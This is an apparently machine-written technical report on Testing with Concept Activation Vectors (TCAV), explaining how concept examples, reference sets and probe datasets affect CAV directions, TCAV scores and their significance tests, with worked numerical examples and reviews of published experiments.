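# How the choice of concept examples and probe datasets changes TCAV conclusions

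## How does TCAV turn examples into an importance score?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for measuring how much a trained neural network relies on a human concept, such as stripes, when it recognises a class, such as zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for image classifiers. It belongs to concept-based interpretability, machine learning research that tries to explain models in terms people already use.

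An image classifier passes pixel values through layers of arithmetic, none of which is labeled "stripes". Saliency maps, an older tool, highlight the pixels that most affect the prediction for one picture, so a person has to look through many pictures and guess what the highlighted regions have in common. TCAV gives a single number for a concept and a class, across all the pictures of that class, without retraining the model. The user defines the concept by supplying examples, and it need not be one of the model's own classes. This freedom is much of the method's appeal, but it also means that two analysts with the same model and the same question can get different answers.

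### From pictures to a direction

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model uses stripes to recognise zebras. The analyst first gathers a concept set of M images that show stripes, such as fabric, wallpaper and awnings, and a reference set of N images, usually random photographs, to represent images in general. The analyst uses photographs of zebras later, but not to define the concept.

The references can also be chosen to make a narrower comparison. Kim and colleagues build a "relative CAV" by contrasting striped textures with dotted and meshed ones, to distinguish stripes from other patterns.

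Next, the analyst picks a layer of the network, runs all M + N images through the model up to that layer, and records their activations, the numbers the layer computes for each image. Kim and colleagues write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of input $x$ at layer $l$. These activations form a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a convolutional network, a layer holds a grid of values for each channel, and Kim and colleagues flatten these grids into one list. A layer 14 positions wide, 14 high and 512 channels deep therefore gives each image 100,352 coordinates.

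A linear classifier then separates the two groups of points. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and sorts the image as striped if the total, $w \cdot a + b$, is positive. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary. The weights $w$ form a vector that is perpendicular, or normal, to this boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length one, this vector is the concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$. The classifier rarely separates the groups perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts its typical accuracy at 80–95%.

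There are two common ways to get the vector. One is to fit a classifier, either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine. Logistic regression models the probability of the concept as $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and chooses the weights that make the true labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. A support vector machine chooses a boundary with a wide margin and penalises examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side; according to Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, it is the default in the original TCAV code. The other way skips the fitting and subtracts one average from another:

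$$v_C^l = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_l(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_l(z_j)$$

where the $x_i$ are the concept examples and the $z_j$ the references. This "difference of means" is much cheaper, with an average speed-up of about 46 times in a comparison that Wenkmann and Garreau cite.

For example, if a layer has only two activations, and the striped images average (4, 5) while the references average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a unit-length CAV of (0.6, 0.8).

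### From a direction to a score

So far the analyst knows only that the model's activations differ between striped pictures and other pictures. The analyst uses the zebra photographs to test whether the zebra output depends on that difference.

Let $h_{l,k}$ stand for the rest of the network, the part that turns activations at layer $l$ into the logit for class $k$ (the raw class score, before the network converts it into a probability). For a zebra photograph $x$, the analyst computes how fast the zebra logit changes when the activations move a tiny distance along the CAV. Kim and colleagues call this the conceptual sensitivity:

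$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with each activation, and the dot product weights those rates by the CAV. In the two-activation example, a photograph whose gradient is (2, −1) has a concept sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. A photograph with gradient (1, −2) has a sensitivity of −1.0, so the same step lowers the logit. The gradient differs between photographs because the layers above are not linear.

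The TCAV score is the share of photographs in the class, $X_k$, for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept direction pushes almost every input towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes almost every input away, and a score around 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

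The TCAV score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes, so a sensitivity of 0.4 counts as much as one of 40. A score of 0.8 for stripes therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes too. The *TCAV NLP* tutorial for Captum, a widely used interpretability library, describes both versions.

Sign-counting also makes some layers unsuitable. If no non-linear step follows the chosen layer, every input has the same gradient and therefore the same sensitivity, so a single CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

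### The significance test

An analyst can compute a CAV from any two sets of images. Splitting random photographs into two sets and training a classifier to tell them apart still produces a CAV, and that CAV also has a TCAV score for zebras.

To screen out such accidents, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times over, typically 500, with a new batch of random references each time. Each run gives its own TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean of the scores with 0.5:

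$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T / \sqrt{R}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the mean score, $s_T$ the standard deviation of the scores and $R$ the number of runs. The test is two-sided because a mean well below 0.5 is informative as well: the concept then counts against the class. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold when an analyst runs several tests (they halve it), and they discard concepts that fail. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras until the test removed it; among the CAVs that survived, "striped" consistently came out as the most important concept for the class.

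A concept can pass this test even when its effect is small. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean score of 0.52 tested against 0.5 gives t ≈ 4.5, which passes easily. The test also doesn't measure how much the choice of striped images affected the score, because every run uses the same concept set.

Later analyses differ somewhat from the 2017 procedure. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept by default. They compare the scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained to separate one random set from another, and use Welch's t-test (which allows the two groups to have different variances) with a threshold of 0.01. The mean score of the random CAVs is often very close to 0.5, so this test usually has nearly the same baseline as a test against 0.5. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* works through the zebra example with 10 random sets of 50 images, a threshold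 of 0.05 and no Bonferroni correction, and "dotted" fails the test there too. Analysts normally report the average score over the runs.

### Where the examples come from

Some analysts choose every concept example by hand. To find out what a network associates with dumbbells, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and "arms" scored as more important than the other concepts they tried. Wenkmann and Garreau hand-pick text examples, defining concepts for a film-review classifier with lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. The reference examples come from elsewhere, usually the model's training data or a similar large pool.

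Concept examples can also come from a dataset that already has concept labels. Kim and colleagues took many of their concepts from such datasets. In tabular data, the label may be a column, such as the sex attribute in the census data that Wenkmann and Garreau use to study an income classifier.

For images, the usual source of concept examples is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau, Zhou and colleagues built it in *Network Dissection* (2017) for a different method, which matches single neurons to concepts. They merged ADE (scenes, objects and parts), two sets of annotations for the Pascal images, OpenSurfaces (materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) reports that Broden has over 60,000 images, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports 1,197 concepts.

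Most labels in Broden apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. Each label has at least 10 images, but the number varies widely. Bau and colleagues report an average of 38 images per scene label, 140 per texture label and 491 per object label.

With a labelled dataset, the examples and non-examples can come from the same collection, such as all the images labelled "dog" and images without that label. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this separately with two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The examples and non-examples can also come from different collections. Captum's *TCAV Image* takes its 120 striped images from Broden's texture folder but samples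 its non-examples from ImageNet, a large photo collection used to train many classifiers.

Replacing one small set of striped photographs with another, while keeping the same reference images, changes only the concept examples. Switching from ADE20k to Pascal replaces both the concept images and the non-examples, and usually changes the ratio between them, so a difference in the result has several possible causes.

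Ramaswamy and colleagues use "probe dataset" for a whole labelled collection such as ADE20k, whereas Nicolson and colleagues use it for the positive and negative examples of one concept. In this report, "probe dataset" always has the wider meaning, and the positive and negative examples for a single concept are called its concept set and reference set.

### Cosine similarity, AUC and base rate

Two analysts who define "striped" with different images end up with two CAVs at the same layer of the same model. Cosine similarity measures how far the two vectors point the same way:

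$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The CAV (0.6, 0.8) from the example above has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6) and of 0 with (0.8, −0.6). Cosine similarity can also compare an image with a CAV. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the three closest were pinstripes.

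Researchers also check whether each CAV picks out stripes, which cosine similarity does not measure. They test the classifier behind the CAV on images it has not seen, using accuracy or AUC (area under the ROC curve). The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two striped images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two plain ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The striped image scores higher in three of the four striped–plain pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two CAVs can both have a high AUC despite low cosine similarity, because in a space with thousands of dimensions quite different directions may each separate their own examples well.

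The base rate is the share of a dataset's examples in which a concept is present. Ramaswamy and colleagues report a base rate for dogs of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. That is roughly 1,200 images with a dog in Pascal and about 100 in ADE20k, although ADE20k is almost twice as large. Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier at such rates, because one that never predicts "dog" would be right on 99.5% of ADE20k. Its AUC would be 0.5 if it gave every image the same score.

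## How does a change of examples reach the score?

Suppose an analyst draws 30 striped pictures from a large pool and finds that stripes matter to the zebra class. A colleague who repeats the work can change the examples in three ways: draw another 30 pictures from the same pool, draw 300 instead of 30, or use a different pool, such as animal coats instead of fabrics. A new draw shifts the CAV at random, and the number of pictures determines how large those random shifts are. A different pool shifts the CAV's average position, and drawing more pictures from that pool does not undo the shift. The same is true of the reference images.

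In each case, new examples rotate the CAV, which alters the concept sensitivity of each zebra photograph. The TCAV score changes only if some of those sensitivities change sign.

### How far the direction moves

The difference of means shows the size of the random moves most simply. Take a single activation first. The average of that activation over M independent striped pictures has a variance of 1/M times its variance over the whole pool, and the same holds for the N references. The two draws are independent, so the variances add when one average is subtracted from the other. Summing over all the activations gives the total variance of the CAV:

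$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{M} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{N}$$

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result in matrix form. The total variance is the average squared distance between one CAV and the mean of all the CAVs the analyst could have drawn, measured before the CAVs are scaled to length one. The matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the concept and reference activations, and the trace (tr) adds up the variances of the individual activations.

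If both traces are 1, 30 striped pictures and 30 references give a total variance of 1/30 + 1/30 = 0.067. Raising N from 30 to 3,000 only lowers it to 0.034, because the striped pictures contribute 0.033 however many references there are. Adding 30 more striped pictures at that point lowers the total to 0.017. Unfortunately, labelled examples of a concept are much harder to get than random photographs.

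The formula also assumes independent pictures. Thirty crops from three photographs of awnings count as something closer to M = 3.

A change of pool adds a term that doesn't shrink. Let $\mu_A$ be the mean activation over fabrics and $\mu_B$ the mean over animal coats. If both pools have the same spread and the references come from one common pool, the expected squared distance between a CAV from each is

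$$\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 + 2\left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{M} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{N}\right)$$

Suppose the squared distance between the means is 0.05. With 30 examples of each kind, the squared distance is 0.183 between CAVs from different pools and 0.133 between CAVs from the same pool, so the difference between fabrics and coats is easy to miss. With 3,000 of each, these distances fall to 0.051 and 0.001, which makes the difference between the pools easier to see.

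Schnoor and colleagues found that the share of positive sensitivities for the same attribute and class could differ considerably depending on how they built the attribute's direction from labelled images. They tested ten attributes on ten bird classes in CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs with attribute labels, and built two benchmark directions for each attribute. The pooled direction runs from all the birds without the attribute to all the birds with it. It may partly encode species, because some species have the attribute far more often than others. The balanced direction takes the same difference within each species and then averages over species.

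Schnoor and colleagues then estimated CAVs from 40, 160 and 400 examples. The estimates became steadier with more examples, but the error against the balanced benchmark rose modestly for some of the scores they tried. They attribute this rise to the gap between the two directions, which random error had partly hidden in the smaller samples.

### A limit for each concept set

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept set fixed and redraw only the references. The variance of the difference of means then reduces to tr(Σ₋)/N. In the example with 3,000 references, that is 0.0003, about a hundredth of the variance when the striped pictures also change.

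Their Theorem 4.1 extends this to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Write $\beta_N$ for the CAV fitted with N references. As N grows,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The fitted CAV scatters around a limit $\beta_\infty$ in a bell-shaped distribution whose variance falls as 1/N, so ten times as many references should cut the variance to a tenth. The theorem requires that references lie on every side of the concept set's mean and that extreme activations are rare. It also assumes that the CAV converges to some limit, and proves only how fast the scatter shrinks and what shape it has.

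Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments broadly agree with the theorem. They varied N from 10 to 300 in image, text, tabular and vision-language models, and the CAV's variance fell in all of them, though it followed 1/N less closely than the theorem might suggest. For an early layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, they fitted the curve 7.71/N + 0.0999 to the logistic-regression results. On that curve, going from 10 to 100 references cuts the variance about fivefold, and at 300 the constant makes up most of the variance. With the difference of means, the constant for the same layer was only 0.0106. The theorem concerns very large N, so a constant fitted over this range doesn't contradict it, but an analyst with a few hundred references shouldn't count on a full tenfold reduction in variance from using ten times as many references.

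The limit itself depends on the concept set. For the difference of means this is plain, because $\beta_\infty$ is the mean of the concept set minus the mean of the reference pool. For logistic regression, the proof in the appendix to Wenkmann and Garreau leads to the condition

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z\,e^{\beta_\infty \cdot z}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta_\infty \cdot z}\big]} = \bar{x} - \frac{\lambda}{M}\,\beta_\infty$$

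where $z$ is the activation vector of a random reference, $\bar{x}$ the mean of the concept set and λ the strength of the penalty. The left side is a weighted mean of the references in which those lying further along the CAV count for more, a device that statisticians call exponential tilting. The limiting CAV is the one whose weights pull the references' mean to the concept set's mean, less a correction for the penalty.

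The concept set enters this equation only through its mean and its size M. The result about the mean comes from Owen (2007), *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, which studied data with a few cases of one class and an unlimited number of the other. Without a penalty, the correction disappears and the limit depends on the rare cases, in Owen's words, "only through their sample mean". According to Goldman and Zhang (2022), *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, the variance around the limit also depends on that mean and not on how the rare cases are arranged. So a varied set of striped pictures and a repetitive one have the same limiting CAV if they have the same mean and size. But replacing one picture in a set of 30 with an odd one shifts the mean by a thirtieth of the distance between the two pictures.

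The effect of size is easier to see if the references follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma_-$. The condition then has an explicit solution:

$$\beta_\infty = \left(\Sigma_- + \frac{\lambda}{M} I\right)^{-1}(\bar{x} - m)$$

Suppose two activations have reference variances of 1 and 0.01, a difference in means of (1, 0.1) and λ = 1. With M = 10, the limit is (0.91, 0.91). Copying each of the ten pictures ten times raises M to 100 without changing the mean, but the limit becomes (0.99, 5.0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the first. More examples weaken the penalty relative to the data, so the classifier relies more on the activation that varies little among the references.

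*Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) identifies a family of classifiers that shares the limit of logistic regression and others that do not. The original TCAV code uses the hinge loss by default. In the limiting objective that Wenkmann and Garreau write down for this loss, no term involves the concept examples, because their share of the average loss goes to zero. A classifier with all its weights at zero, which labels everything "not striped", then minimizes that objective. This is unlikely to matter with a few hundred references, but adding more and more of them isn't safe unless the analyst also gives the two groups equal weight.

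### What the t-test leaves out

Agreement between reruns can overstate how stable a CAV is when the reruns share concept pictures. If the variance of the activations spreads over many dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the cosine similarity of two CAVs is roughly the fraction of their squared length that they share. Suppose the squared distance between the means of the concept and reference pools is 0.1, both traces are 1, M = 30 and N = 3,000. Two CAVs built from the same 30 striped pictures and different references then have a cosine similarity of about 0.998, because they share the sampling error from those pictures. The similarity falls to about 0.75 if the striped pictures differ too.

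The significance test of Kim and colleagues has the same blind spot, since all its runs share one concept set. As a rough model, let the choice of concept set shift the score with a standard deviation of $\sigma_C$, and let the choice of references shift it with a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$. The mean over R runs with one concept set then has a variance of

$$\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}$$

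The t-test estimates only the second term, because the first shifts every run by the same amount. With $\sigma_C$ = 0.1, $\sigma_R$ = 0.05 and 500 runs, the test's standard error is about 0.002, but a new concept set would typically move the mean by about 0.1.

Two analysts could both get highly significant results and still disagree. If one concept set gives a mean score of 0.70 and another gives 0.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 over 500 runs, the t-values against 0.5 are about 89 and −45. The first analyst concludes that stripes count towards "zebra", and the second that they count against it. Each has shown that one set of pictures, contrasted with draws from one reference pool, gives a score different from 0.5. More runs would move both t-values further from zero without settling the disagreement. One remedy, covered in a later section, is to redraw the concept set.

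### Similar directions with different scores

How much the TCAV score changes when the CAV rotates depends on the gradients of the class. For example, the CAVs (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8, which most people would call close. Suppose the zebra class has five photographs with the gradients below.

| Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity along (2, 1) | Sensitivity along (1, 2) |
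|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| (2, −1.5) | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| (1, −0.8) | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| **TCAV score** | **1.0** | **0.4** |

Scaling the CAVs to length one would shrink the sensitivities without changing their signs. Three of the five gradients point into the narrow region between the two boundaries, where one CAV gives a positive sensitivity and the other a negative one, so switching CAVs lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.4.

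Two CAVs can also be almost perpendicular and give the same TCAV score. The CAVs (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine similarity of 1/26, or about 0.04. On a photograph with gradient (1, 0.1, 0.1), both give a sensitivity of 1.5. If all the zebra photographs have gradients close to this one, both CAVs score 1.0. The two CAVs differ mainly in activations that hardly affect the zebra logit. Vectors for one concept from ADE20k and Pascal could therefore have a low cosine similarity and still give similar TCAV scores.

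There is a simple rule for gradients that point in all directions equally. Two CAVs span a plane, and only the part of the gradient that lies in this plane affects the two sensitivities. Its direction is equally likely to be anywhere on a full circle. If the angle between the CAVs is θ, the signs differ in two opposite wedges of the circle, each θ wide. Hence

$$P(\text{opposite signs}) = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

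A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 36.9 degrees, so the rule predicts opposite signs on 20% of inputs. For a cosine similarity of 0.04, it predicts opposite signs on 49%. The actual shares in the two examples were 60% and 0%.

Real gradients don't follow the rule. If every direction were as likely as its opposite, half the sensitivities would be positive on average for any CAV, so every concept would have an expected score of 0.5 and TCAV would be useless. A score reliably far from 0.5 on a large class is a sign that the gradients point in some directions more often than in the opposite ones. We would also expect this because pictures of zebras tend to switch on many of the same units in the layers above, and the gradient depends on the weights of the units that are on.

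A slightly better model lets the gradients scatter evenly around a mean gradient $g$, with a standard deviation of τ in each direction. For a CAV $v$ of length one, the expected TCAV score is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{v \cdot g}{\tau}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, that is, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. Only the part of the CAV that lies along the mean gradient counts here. A change of examples that turns the CAV towards or away from $g$ changes the expected score, and one that turns it around $g$ at the same angle doesn't.

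### Inputs with a sensitivity near zero

In the experiments of Wenkmann and Garreau, the variance of the CAV kept falling as they added references, but the variance of the TCAV score often levelled off after an initial fall. They attribute this to borderline inputs in the class, photographs so close to zero sensitivity that a tiny turn of the CAV flips the sign of the sensitivity.

Over repeated draws of references, the sensitivity for a single photograph is roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. It is positive with probability $p = \Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, the form Schnoor and colleagues use. The photograph counts toward the score only when its sensitivity is positive, so this yes-or-no contribution has variance p(1 − p).

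| μ/σ | p at N = 30 | p at N = 300 | p at N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the photograph's sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many references the analyst adds. The variance of its contribution to the score therefore stays at 1/4, the largest value possible for a yes-or-no contribution. Adding references brings the sensitivity closer to zero, but the score counts only its sign.

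More zebra photographs don't average this out either, because the same CAV determines the sign for every photograph. If 60 of 100 photographs are firmly positive, 20 are firmly negative and 20 are borderline with the same gradient, the 20 borderline photographs flip together. The score is then 0.6 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half, a standard deviation of 0.1. If each of the 20 instead had an independent, even chance of being positive, the standard deviation would be 0.022. When the borderline gradients differ and the errors in the CAV are equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that two borderline photographs get opposite signs is the angle between their gradients divided by π. The photographs therefore tend to flip together as long as those angles are mostly below 90 degrees.

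The variance never vanishes only if some sensitivities are exactly zero in the limit, which is probably rare. A photograph whose whole gradient is zero doesn't qualify, because it counts as "not positive" with every CAV. The middle row of the table is the more likely explanation. The sign of a photograph like the one in that row would settle eventually, but it needs about 40,000 references to be 98% certain, and the experiments stopped at 300.

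The floor on the score's variance differs greatly between experiments. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted a floor of 0.00134, a standard deviation of about 0.04, for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in the early ResNet-50 layer with logistic regression. For their income classifier with the hinge loss, the fitted floors were between 0.053 and 0.098, or standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.31, so a single run could easily put the score on either side of 0.5.

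Averaging over runs reduces this scatter, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of runs. But the table also shows that the number of references per run changes the expected score itself, and averaging doesn't remove that effect. If every photograph in the class had μ/σ = 0.1, the expected score would be 0.71 with 30 references per run and 0.96 with 300. Schnoor and colleagues therefore argue against dividing a fixed stock of examples among many runs, because each CAV becomes noisier and the average score moves towards 0.5.

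A photograph can also be borderline with respect to the concept set alone. Suppose its sensitivity would average 0.1 over many sets of 30 striped pictures, and that the activations have a variance of 1 along its gradient. The sensitivity then varies with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, across choices of striped pictures, but only 0.018 across choices of 3,000 references. About 29% of concept sets would make the sensitivity negative. If one of them puts it at −0.1, the sign is negative in practically all of 500 runs, and the analyst could not tell from those runs that most other sets of striped pictures give the opposite sign.

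## How many examples does a concept need?

Published TCAV work has used or recommended from 10 to 300 examples per concept. Several of these numbers come without a comparison of different set sizes, so they don't establish how many examples a concept needs.

### Where the numbers come from

The figure of 30 goes back to the dumbbell study by Kim and colleagues, who claim only that so few pictures were enough "in some cases". Their evidence is that the high score for "arms" agreed with an earlier finding, in which a picture generated to show what a network associates with dumbbells included an arm holding one. This supports the conclusion about arms, but it doesn't show that 30 pictures are enough in general, since Kim and colleagues report no second search with another 30 pictures and no run with 15 or 60.

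*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025; a different Kim from the TCAV paper's first author) gives a lower figure, citing the TCAV paper for the suggestion that 10 to 20 images are enough to compute CAVs for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The TCAV paper contains no such suggestion in its main text or appendix. The only number of concept pictures it gives is 30, for dumbbells, so an analyst who wants to justify a set of 10 needs another source.

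The figure of 50 has two origins, and neither is a test of how many examples a hand-picked concept needs. Kim, Choi and colleagues say that Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) used 50 images for 100 ImageNet subclasses. But Ghorbani and colleagues find concepts automatically, by cutting images of a class into patches and grouping patches with similar activations, so their 50 may well count images of the class rather than examples of a concept. Wenkmann and Garreau, citing Bau and colleagues, give 50 as the average number of examples for a typical Broden concept, which doesn't show how many a CAV needs. Judging by the averages that Bau and colleagues report for each kind of label, 50 is roughly right for scenes but much too low for objects.

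In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) use 100 to 300 examples per concept and contrast each concept with the others in its group, such as red with green, blue and yellow. Some of their concepts need no human labelling. For example, they define "red" in one case as the 100 validation images with the strongest red channel. To test whether their results hold, they vary the layer and several other settings, but not the number of examples.

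### Experiments that vary the number

Wenkmann and Garreau ran the broadest comparison. In an appendix, they reversed their main experiments by keeping the procedure for references fixed and varying M, the number of concept examples. For each M, they repeatedly drew M examples at random from a larger pool for the same concept, computed the CAV, and measured how much the CAV, the concept sensitivities and the TCAV score varied between draws.

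| Data | Concepts | Model and layers |
|---|---|---|
| Images | striped, zigzagged, dotted | ResNet-50, two intermediate layers |
| Tables | female, male | income classifier, input layer and first hidden layer |
| Text | positive, negative and neutral adjectives | BERT film-review classifier, two encoder layers |
| Images and text | striped, zigzagged, dotted | CLIP, two layers of its image encoder |

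CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The output in this experiment was its score for how well zebra photographs matched the text "a photo of a zebra".

Larger concept sets gave steadier CAVs and sensitivities in all four settings, though the size of the effect varied by layer and kind of data. The tabular case is perhaps the cleanest, because a column in the data defines "female" exactly, so nobody has to judge whether an example shows the concept.

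The variance of the TCAV score was less predictable. In the earlier ResNet-50 layer, it fell less smoothly than the variance of the CAV, and in the hidden layer of the income classifier, the score could stay noisy even as the CAV stabilized. Wenkmann and Garreau again attribute this to borderline inputs. Doubling the concept set should therefore make the CAV more stable, but it may not stabilize the TCAV score.

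They present these results as plots and fit no formula to them, so the experiments don't yield a recommended M. Some of the agreement at large M also comes from overlap between sets drawn from the same pool. If the analyst draws without replacement, two sets of 60 from a pool of 120 striped pictures share 30 pictures on average, and two sets of 120 are identical. Two analysts who each collected 60 pictures of their own would agree less.

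De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Visual-TCAV* that 30 to 50 pictures could be a reasonable number for a concept. They started with 120 striped pictures for the zebra class and 75 pictures of steeples for the church class, then removed pictures at random to make smaller sets. They tested four set sizes with 50 random runs, always at the final layer of one network, ResNet50V2, and on the same 50 test images. With 30 pictures, the mean absolute error in the concept's score was below 0.01 for both concepts, and the CAV stayed very close to the original. They also conclude that even 5 pictures gave a rough estimate, with a somewhat higher risk of misrepresenting the concept. They add that firm conclusions would require testing many more concepts and networks.

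The score in this experiment is an attribution rather than the TCAV score. It estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much activations that match the concept contribute to the class's logit. De Santis and colleagues compute it by following the logit's gradients as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, weighting each channel by its entry in the CAV, and masking out the parts of the image where the concept is absent. An error below 0.01 in the attribution doesn't guarantee an equally small error in the TCAV score, because the attribution changes smoothly with the CAV's direction, while the TCAV score counts the signs of directional derivatives and can jump.

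Their CAV is also simpler than the usual one. They average each channel over all positions in the picture, which leaves 2,048 numbers at the final layer of ResNet50V2 instead of about 100,000. Stripes that fill a picture look much the same at every position, so the averaging probably removes more noise than signal, and fewer pictures may be enough.

Moreover, each small set came out of the large set that served as the standard. For the difference of means, which De Santis and colleagues use, the expected squared distance between a CAV from M pictures and one from the full set of P pictures is

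$$\left(\frac{1}{M} - \frac{1}{P}\right)\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)$$

if the references stay the same. With M = 30 and P = 120, the factor in front of the trace is 0.025. For two analysts who each collect their own 30 striped pictures it is 2/30, or 0.067, nearly three times as large. The experiment therefore answers a useful question (how much would an analyst lose by discarding most of a large set?), but it understates how far two independent sets of 30 would differ.

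Kim, Choi and colleagues compared importance scores at three set sizes because many of their concepts are rare. Their model forecasts rainfall over Korea, and the concepts are weather mechanisms such as typhoons and stationary fronts, which they labelled with the help of forecasters' reports. Forty-three concepts had at least 50 labelled cases, 63 had at least 20, and 82 had at least 10.

| Samples per concept | Importance score |
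|---|---|
| 10 | 0.098 ± 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.084 ± 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.115 ± 0.022 |

They saw no trend and settled on 20 to cover more concepts. That is a sensible compromise, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether 20 samples are enough. All three scores come from one random seed, so they don't show how much the score for 10 samples would change with another draw. A higher importance score also isn't a sign of a more accurate CAV. Small sets mainly make CAVs vary more from draw to draw, and the three averages could look much like these even if the CAVs from 10 samples were far noisier than those from 50.

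### Sixty pictures and 100,000 activations

Small concept sets carry another risk in large layers, where a classifier can separate almost any two groups of pictures. The layer with 512 channels described earlier gives each picture 100,352 activations. With 30 striped pictures and 30 references, the classifier has to find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that put 60 points on the correct sides of a boundary. We can even ask for more, namely that the total is exactly 1 for every striped picture and exactly −1 for every reference:

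$$w \cdot a_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 60$$

where $a_i$ holds the activations of picture $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 or −1. These are 60 linear equations with 100,353 unknowns. They have infinitely many solutions for any choice of labels, unless the activations of some picture are an exact weighted average of the others' (with negative weights allowed). That practically never happens with 60 different photographs.

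A linear classifier can therefore fit meaningless labels perfectly. There are about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ ways to divide 60 pictures into a "concept" group of 30 and a "reference" group of 30, and the classifier can reproduce every one of them, though only one separates striped pictures from the rest. Perfect accuracy on the training pictures is thus no evidence that the layer represents stripes, because shuffled labels would have given the same result. A strong penalty on the weights or too few training steps may leave a few pictures misclassified, but that doesn't make training accuracy any more informative.

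Pfau and colleagues trained concept vectors on shuffled labels to see what TCAV scores arise without a concept. They found that TCAV's t-test underestimates how widely those scores spread. In one check, they paired texture concepts with great white sharks because a link seemed unlikely, but the textures were significant under the t-test in every layer they tried. The network may use texture to recognise sharks, but such a uniform result is suspicious.

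At these set sizes, the problem remains even after averaging over positions. With 512 activations per picture, a linear classifier can still reproduce any labelling of up to 513 pictures in general position, and exactly half of all labellings of 1,026 such pictures. Sixty pictures is far below either number.

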